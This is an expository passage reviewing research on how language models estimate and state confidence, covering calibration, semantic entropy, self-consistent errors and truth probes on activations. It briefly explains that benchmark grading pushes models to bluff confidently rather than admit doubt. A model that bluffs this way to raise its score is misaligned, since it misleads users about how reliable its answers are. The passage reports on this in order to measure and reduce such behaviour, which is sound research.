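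P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's prediction, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model on the results. If 20 answers were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, and the model learned to predict the label. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a story. They were often poorly calibrated on tasks other than trivia.

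A model could predict its own successes well by learning which questions are generally hard. To check, the researchers compared two equally capable models with different training data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that models can judge their own answers well after seeing a few examples, and that larger models do it better. The researchers also trained an extra output, P(IK), to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer, and found that it only partly generalises across tasks. The paper's main results concern token probabilities and this extra output, though people often cite it as evidence that a model can tell you when it's unsure. They did try training models to state a confidence from 0% to 100% in words, but continued with the extra output after early experiments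 showed no major gains.

### What post-training does to calibration

Ordinary next-word training pushes a model towards calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model gives too much total probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down and all others up would lower its training loss. By the time training ends, it has already made any such easy improvement, so little miscalibration of this kind should remain.

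Post-training rewards particular answers, which removes this pressure. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kadavath and colleagues found the same pattern in their own assistant models, but largely corrected it by dividing all the token scores by 2.5 before applying softmax. For two options, this changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.86 and 0.14. The same constant worked on three different tests, so the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme and left the underlying information intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no constant could correct.

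Post-training also affects whether a model admits doubt. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true, but a typical test would give it no credit.

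Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One says it doesn't know the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. If only correct answers earn points, the guesser scores 70 and the other model scores 60, so a developer who tunes models for high scores will end up with the guesser. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, while the tenth may give partial credit for abstaining.

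They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected gain from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. The guesser in the example would drop to −200 and the honest model would keep its 60.

This incentive-based account of why models bluff is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much bluffing the incentives cause. It also applies more directly to abstaining than to stated confidence. Under the usual grading, a model that adds "30% sure" to its answer gets the same score as it would without the number, so training for these tests does nothing to make the number accurate. Developers would have to reward accurate numbers separately, for instance with the Brier score.

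### Where the stated number comes from

A model could produce a confidence rating in at least two ways. It could compute the rating only when asked, using the question and its answer. Or it could evaluate the answer as it finishes writing it, store the result in its activations, and retrieve it when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these hypotheses, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B.

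Gemma first answered trivia questions, usually in a few words. The researchers then gave it each question with its answer and asked it to rate its confidence with only a phrase such as "almost certain". These ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

The hypotheses are testable because the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In this prompt, a line break follows the answer and the request for a rating comes later, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. Kumaran and colleagues compared the line break with the token right after it, which served as a control, and with the final colon, where the model starts to write its rating.

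**Steering.** The researchers used the difference between Gemma's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers as a "confidence direction". Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This worked best in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering had no effect at the control token or at the position from which Gemma began its answer.

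**Patching.** They erased the answer by replacing the activations at its tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the line break brought back part of the confidence, most at layer 25. Restoring the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only in late layers, where the model is about to write the rating anyway. Restoring the control token brought back none of it.

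To test whether the line break just holds the content of the answer, the researchers moved its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence answer's rating. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect.

**Attention blocking.** The last experiment stopped some tokens from reading others. When the final colon couldn't read the question or the answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when it couldn't read the control token. Stopping the colon from reading the line break had no effect either, perhaps because the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them could pass the information on. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the same block changed about 21% of the ratings. Stopping the line break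 from reading the answer changed about 20%, in earlier layers.

The tests are strong evidence that Gemma evaluates its answer before anyone asks it to, and that its later rating uses that evaluation. A similar pattern appeared in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and exam questions, and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

Kumaran and colleagues also go too far in saying that they ruled out computation on request. The instruction tokens come after the answer, so the model could do some of the evaluating at those tokens, before the final colon. Blocking the supposed main route changed only a fifth of the ratings, compared with a tenth for a control, so other routes probably matter.

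The stored evaluation seems to contain more than Gemma's token probabilities. Six measures based on the token probabilities of the answer explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. A separate probing test in the paper puts the figure for the line break at about 75%, so the exact value depends on the set-up, but both values are far above 10%.

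The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for Gemma's stated confidence, so an observer with token probabilities would do slightly better to use those than to ask Gemma. The researchers call the stored signal a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It may be richer, but some of the extra 28 points of variance could come from quirks, such as a tendency to give high ratings on certain topics.

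### Whether the model acts on its confidence

If a model's stated confidence reflects an internal state, that state should also affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. They measured the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on each question, both from token probabilities and by asking the models. They then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

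The confidence a model stated in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on in the second, with an effect about ten times larger than those of the other predictors the researchers tried, such as question topic. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the ratings seem to contain information about what a model will do that its token probabilities lack.

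The researchers also steered Gemma. Pushing its activations towards high confidence made it abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they found the steering direction by ranking questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. The direction therefore partly encodes a tendency to abstain, so we would expect steering along it to change how often the model abstains. The prediction results don't have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before they offered the abstain option.

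### Frontier models and small models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the stated confidence of 15 commercial models. It has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and things nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gives an answer and a probability from 0 to 100% that it is correct. Guessing at random among the four options with 25% confidence each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models got 0.103, and five did worse than random guessing.

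The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it is better to compare it with the Brier score the model would get by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy a. That baseline is a(1 − a).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Flat guess at own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
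| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leaders are tied, but Claude's stated confidence contributed more to its score, since Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.143 by giving the same confidence on every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence did no better than a constant one, and Flash-Lite's did much worse. The human, who had internet access and one minute per question, gained the most from stating a confidence.

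Models did well at recognising the unknowable questions, and usually gave their confidence as 25%. But the prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among four options, which gives them the expected answer. They also guessed correctly on much more than a quarter of these questions, so 25% was too low.

Newer models seem to do even better, though on easier questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a hundred trivia questions and dropped one whose answer is disputed. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. These figures are rough because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Claude only eight.

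Automatic grading had at first marked several right answers wrong, for example "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell". When a confident right answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident, so grading errors may explain some of the overconfidence reported in other studies. The researchers also had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims and give its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted, so a reader who trusted every claim rated above 80% would have accepted most of the errors.

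Small models' stated confidence is far less reliable on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited open models with one to eight billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, its five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time but typically claimed to be around 90% sure. Their average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Confidence measured from their token probabilities was 25 to 60 points lower than their stated confidence, so the probabilities reflected doubt that the models didn't state. On four easier benchmarks, stated and token-based calibration differed little, and neither was consistently better.

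We can't attribute the whole difference between the two groups to model size. A model that scores 20% on an exam has much more room for overconfidence than one that scores 76%, and none of these studies gave both groups the same questions.

### The inverted result

Even the small models in the audit were only overconfident, but Mason and Anand found models that tended to report more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. When they asked models from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families "How confident are you in this answer?", the AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. This would be useful to an auditor, who could reverse the scores and turn an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70, about as good as Gemma's.

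The paper's appendices describe the entropy experiment in detail, including the questions, the grading and a human check, but they don't give a protocol for the confidence test. The paper doesn't say how many questions that test used, what scale the models answered on, how the researchers turned replies into numbers, or whether an honest refusal counted as correct. The raw data files that the appendix lists are also from the entropy experiment.

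One possible explanation is that the test included questions about invented things. Mason and Anand report that confidence was moderate on known facts and highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The trivia questions used by Kumaran and Meyer and their colleagues all have answers, so those studies can't show what happens when a question has a false premise. A model could be good at telling its strong trivia answers from its weak ones and still describe a fictional disease with complete confidence.

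But this explanation can't fully account for the result if the test used the same mix of questions as the entropy experiment, where 80 of the 100 answerable questions were about ordinary facts, like the capital of France. For the AUROC to fall to 0.30 on right and wrong answers to those questions, the models would have to be less sure of ordinary facts than of answers they made up, which is hard to believe.

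Refusals might explain this. In the entropy experiment, 606 of the 800 responses were correct. At most 400 of those can have been answers to answerable questions, so at least a third of the correct responses were refusals. If a model says "I don't know" and then rates its confidence at zero, this grading counts that as a correct response with no confidence. Suppose every refusal was rated below every wrong answer, and the models were about equally confident in all their other responses. The AUROC would then be about 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33, which is in the reported range, even though the models' confidence in their actual answers would be no worse than chance. This explanation assumes that Mason and Anand scored the test this way, which is a guess.

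Model size probably matters too, since the four models in the entropy experiment had only four to eight billion parameters, and three of their families also appear in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit. However, small size explains overconfidence better than it explains inversion. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer may be overconfident, but its AUROC is 0.5, whereas inversion means an AUROC below 0.5.

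Wording seems to matter less in strong models than in weak ones. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent wordings to ask about the same answers, the confidence scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and the AUROC stayed between 0.909 and 0.959. In the small-model audit, one rewording caused Mistral 7B's replies to contain a readable number less than 5% of the time on three of the five benchmarks. A question that names no scale, like the one Mason and Anand quote, could easily cause similar problems.

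So the inverted result is a reason to test a small model before relying on its stated confidence, particularly on questions that may have a false premise, but it isn't good evidence that models in general are most confident when they fabricate. Rewarding a text-only model by the Brier score would lead it to pair accurate confidence with accurate answers wherever someone can check the answers, although Mason and Anand argue that no training signal would do this.

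### Does the number express a belief?

A model's stated confidence can be useful even if it doesn't report what the model believes. A model might output "75%" because a person would write that in the same place. If it imitated a well-calibrated person closely enough, its numbers would be well calibrated too. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute confidence to models usually mean that the models literally have credences, or degrees of belief. They think it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that even if models do, the current ways of measuring them may not work.

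Keeling and Street's main argument against stated confidence is that the program picks each word at random. If a model could have said 60% or 90% when asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the number it gave can't simply be its credence. Asking a hundred times would show the spread of answers, but the user can widen or narrow that spread by changing the sampling settings. They accept that some settings are natural, namely the ones that reproduce the probabilities learned in training. They still object that nobody has explained how a credence would show up in the answers.

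The point about randomness shows only that a single report is a noisy measurement. The lack of a known mechanism is a better objection, and it was fair in 2024. In experiments on Gemma, researchers have since found part of the mechanism, an internal signal that forms before the model is asked for its confidence. Changing that signal changes the confidence the model states.

The best reply comes from comparing what models say with what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) reason in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that if a model has a degree of belief, one number should predict both. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked 16 questions, some for a probability and others for a decision. The decision questions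 sometimes included a stated threshold, a penalty for each kind of mistake, or a bet at given odds.

Their statistical model assumes a hidden belief z between 0 and 1 for each case. For a yes-or-no decision it says

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)), and α and β are constants for each question. The researchers estimated z from the probability questions alone and then predicted the decisions. For the most capable models the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate for kinds of question, and whole areas, that the statistical model had never seen. Letting z consist of two numbers didn't detectably improve them. Stated probabilities were among the better measurements of z, especially in capable models. In weaker models the link between belief and action was loose.

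This answers the objection that the numbers are only imitation, at least for strong models, since a model that just copied human phrasing wouldn't be expected to bet in line with its stated confidence. It doesn't fully answer Keeling and Street, who use "credence" to mean a mental state that causes behaviour. A number can predict behaviour without being a state of any kind. Smolin and Wilder allow that one might think having a belief is just behaving as if one had it, and anyone who thinks so will find the reply decisive. Others will also need evidence about causes, which so far comes mostly from Gemma and a few other open models.

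Another objection is that real degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that the ones models report don't. Meyer and colleagues asked models how likely their answers were to be wrong and subtracted the reply from one. The result differed from the original confidence rating by an average of about 4 points for DeepSeek and 7 for Claude, so the models were nearly consistent. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also break these laws, and nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs.

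Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case can shift meaningfully as it reasons. They let a model reason for a while, continued from that point several times, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each continuation. A stated confidence therefore applies to one run of the model at one moment, and a user who asks again in a new conversation may get a different number because the model has reached a different view.

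## Asking the same question many times

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A user who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong. An observer who sees only a model's text can treat such conflicts as a warning.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so the observer has to work out which replies conflict. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed measuring how much the replies vary in meaning, which they called semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined the method and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could easily have produced a different one.

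### How semantic entropy works

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that in the context of the question neither could be true without the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy over groups, SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the total for group c.

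An observer without token probabilities can use each group's share of the answers as p(c). Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well, so semantic entropy can be computed from text alone.

One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names G12D instead. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C, three say G12D and one names some other protein. Then

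SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Suppose that all ten answers are worded differently. Counting each wording as its own group gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the most that ten answers can have. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The result would still be 2.30 nats if all ten answers named G12C, although the semantic entropy would then be zero. Counting wordings would therefore make a model that always gives the same answer look extremely uncertain.

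Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong too. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The method groups two answers only if each entails the other, and "1998" doesn't entail "1 October 1998". It therefore put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

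### How well it predicts mistakes

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school maths problems. For each question, they sampled one extra answer with little randomness, had GPT-4 grade it, and checked whether semantic entropy was higher when that answer was wrong. The AUROCs below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

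| Method | What the observer needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True), with examples in the prompt | Token probabilities | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | Ten answers with probabilities | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the last state | Activations and graded examples | 0.687 |

A method that uses only outputs beat a classifier with access to activations, even though outputs can't contain more information than activations about what a model knows. The classifier was simple and learned from at most a few hundred graded questions per set, so its score is weak evidence of how much information the activations contain.

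For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 minor public figures and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times, which made 2,700 extra answers in total. Semantic entropy over these answers was better at detecting false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

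Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are even better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "don't know they know" it. This seems too generous, because the experiment shows that an outsider can detect a model's uncertainty by sampling its answers, but not that the model has any access to that uncertainty.

### Replications and cheaper versions

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Many earlier studies, including that of Kuhn and colleagues, had graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. When a language model graded the answers instead, several rival methods got much worse, while semantic entropy held up fairly well, at 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral.

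But wrong answers also tended to be longer. With a few example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy scored 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral, while the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.721 and 0.713. The difference for Mistral is only 0.019. This may be partly because the grader counted refusals as mistakes. A model that refuses all ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method would treat its refusals as trustworthy answers.

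Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) matched the original AUROC with 59% of the samples. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will be zero. Ciosek and colleagues instead average the entropy over all the probabilities that could have produced the samples. If there are two possible meanings and every split between them is equally likely beforehand, ten identical answers give an estimate of 0.25 nats, and a single answer gives 0.50. They also use the token probabilities of the sampled answers, so even one sample can be informative.

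Observers with access to a model's activations can avoid repeated sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations, so only the training stage needs many samples.

### When every answer agrees and is wrong

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for such errors, which a model might learn from false statements in its training data. How much this limits the method depends on how common the errors are.

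Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a model's most probable answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 sampled answers shared its meaning. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions and measured how well each method separated right answers from each kind of error.

| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
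|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have an entropy near zero, and no right answer can have an entropy below zero, so the method can hardly do better than chance at telling them apart. It scores below 0.5 because models sometimes vary their right answers. The probe's results suggest that the activations often contain some sign of the error even when 15 samples show none, though the probe did worse on these errors than on others.

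Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. If that trend continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. But different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. An observer who sees only text could therefore detect some of these errors by asking a second model.

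Common misconceptions are particularly hard for this method. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Semantic entropy from five answers had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Semantic Energy* (2025) partly addresses this by using the raw token scores from before softmax, so two sets of identical answers can still get different values.

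Agreement among a model's answers measures consistency, which is correlated with being right, and this is why the AUROCs above are mostly well over 0.5. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty methods only cluster a model's answers and are "fundamentally blind to factual reality". But an observer without an answer key can't get more than a correlation. Agreement on a wrong answer also doesn't show that the model lacks the right one, since a model can recognise a correct answer that never appears in 1,000 samples.

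### Ignorance and variety

Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. A model asked ten times to name a French city might name a different one each time, for an entropy of 2.30 nats.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more information would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variety or chance in the thing itself, so it would remain however much the model learned. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate the two.

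Samples alone can't do it in general. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. One way to measure its ignorance is the divergence between the right distribution q and the model's distribution p:

D = Σ q(c) ln(q(c)/p(c))

D is ln 2, or about 0.69, if only A is right and zero if A and B are equally good answers, but the observer sees the same samples in both cases.

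Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that existing uncertainty measures do well on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", whose answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia". They report that over half of the questions in one collection of real queries are ambiguous, as are about 16% of those in TriviaQA, a standard trivia benchmark that is supposed to have clear answers.

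Sampling is also poor at identifying ambiguous questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.54 on the real queries, while a classifier on a middle layer's activations reached 0.73. On TriviaQA both scored 0.56. One reason may be that models don't always vary their answers when a question is unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B often kept to one reading of such questions, so its uncertainty scores were too low. Some models' stated confidence was better at identifying unclear questions.

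An observer can try to separate the two kinds by clarifying the question first. In a method called clarification ensembling, a model writes several clarified versions C of a question x, and then answers each. The total entropy of the answers Y splits into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + H(Y | C, x)

The first part is the disagreement between versions, which indicates ambiguity, and the second is the disagreement within each version, which indicates ignorance. If a model always answers "anagram" to one version of the letters question and "dyslexia" to the other, and the versions are equally likely, the first part is 0.69 and the second is zero.

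*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that answers are a poor measure of ambiguity, because two readings of a question can have the same answer. "Where was the last Olympic 100 metres final?" could mean the men's race or the women's, but both were held in the same place. The paper proposes measuring the spread over interpretations directly. This doesn't help with the French cities, where the question is clear but has many answers.

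### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ordinary text contains no question to clarify, and nobody knows the true distribution of next words. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model's predictions in place of that distribution. If a small model is unsure of the next token and a much larger one is nearly certain, the small model probably lacks a fact. If both are unsure, many continuations are probably fine. For example, giving "Finland" a 5% probability after "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of" is a mistake, because Vänern is in Sweden, but giving "lakes" 5% after "Sweden has beautiful" is harmless.

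The researchers ran LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B on new Wikipedia articles. They kept tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, and split them into two groups by whether the large model's entropy was near zero or in the same range. They trained a linear probe to predict a token's group from the small model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's own entropy. Without further training, the same kind of probe scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

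The small model's activations seem to indicate that a specific fact belongs in the next position, even when the model is unsure which fact. The test was easier than real use because the researchers balanced the classes and left out tokens that fell between the two groups. When they included those tokens, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%. Facts that neither model knows also end up in the wrong group.

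Their second method needs only token probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", for which a model might give Sweden 0.4, Norway 0.4 and Europe 0.2, an entropy of 1.52 bits. They then put a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", before the prompt and run the model again. If it now gives Sweden 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy drops to 0.57 bits. They repeat this for each candidate and keep the lowest entropy. They expect a model that lacks the fact to copy the hint, and a model choosing among several valid continuations to mostly ignore it.

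The AUROC was about 0.70 for LLaMA 7B, compared with about 0.55 for its plain entropy. The method failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint whatever the prompt. Yadkori and colleagues later applied a similar idea to whole answers by measuring how much earlier answers in the prompt change later ones. That method also assumes that a model responds to hints differently when it doesn't know the answer, so the Pythia result is a reason to test each model before using the method.

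### Training a model to state what its samples imply

If repeated answers contain a useful signal, perhaps training could build it into the model's stated confidence, making repeated sampling unnecessary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B with a preregistered plan and stopping rules. Before this training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

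Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. Following the plan, Cacioli trained only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to give 95% confidence every time. The AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules required stopping.

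In an unplanned run, Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The model gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%, about equally often. It was right on 22.3% of the questions it gave 5% and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, so its confidence was informative but far too extreme. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as in the failed run, which suggests that the false answers in the training data didn't cause the drop.

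The title is misleading, because the targets count how many samples were correct according to an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, a target based on agreement would be high, but the target here is 5%. This also explains the AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample score, which Cacioli treats as the signal to compress, since a count of correct answers will predict whether another answer to the same question is correct. The experiment is closer to the P(IK) training of Kadavath and colleagues, except that the model states its prediction in words, and it needs questions with known answers.

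On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that wasn't in the training data, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this is hard to attribute to better knowledge because the training also changed the answer format. The study used one small model and one random seed. Before the training, a linear probe on a middle layer predicted trivia mistakes with an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the model's stated confidence reached after training.

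## Facts a model can recognise but never says

If a probe predicts a model's mistakes better than the model's own stated confidence does, some of what the model knows may never reach its output. Researchers first studied this by testing whether a classifier could tell true sentences from false ones using only a model's activations.

### Reading truth from activations

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They ran each sentence through a language model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network on them to label the sentence true or false. On topics missing from the small network's training data, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT 6.7B and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B. When they asked OPT itself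 whether the sentences were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it scored about 54%, barely above chance.

A model can write a sentence that its own activations indicate is false, partly because it commits to each token as it goes. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a sentence places the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of". Many African countries have names that start this way, but Morocco is a kingdom, so no correct ending remained, and the model wrote "Niger". A model may also spread its probability over many correct wordings, leaving each one less likely than a single wrong wording.

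Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find truth in activations without any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Exactly one of the two must be true, so a probe p that tracks truth should give them scores that add up to one. The probe minimises

loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

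where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two statements. The second term stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. The formula never mentions which statement is true, yet the probes were often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that a single direction in a model's activations can separate true from false sentences. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), they showed such directions carry over to new topics and sentence structures. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, concluded that activations hold much more information about truthfulness than earlier work had recognised. They also used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers a model had written.

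### Truth, or something that goes with it

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief grew out of their earlier study, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which found that such probes fail on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30B. In one layer, its accuracy was 82% on scientific facts and 37% on their negations. A probe that ignored the word "not" altogether would have scored about 18% on the negations, so this one was partly ignoring it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised its accuracy on the negated facts to only 57%.

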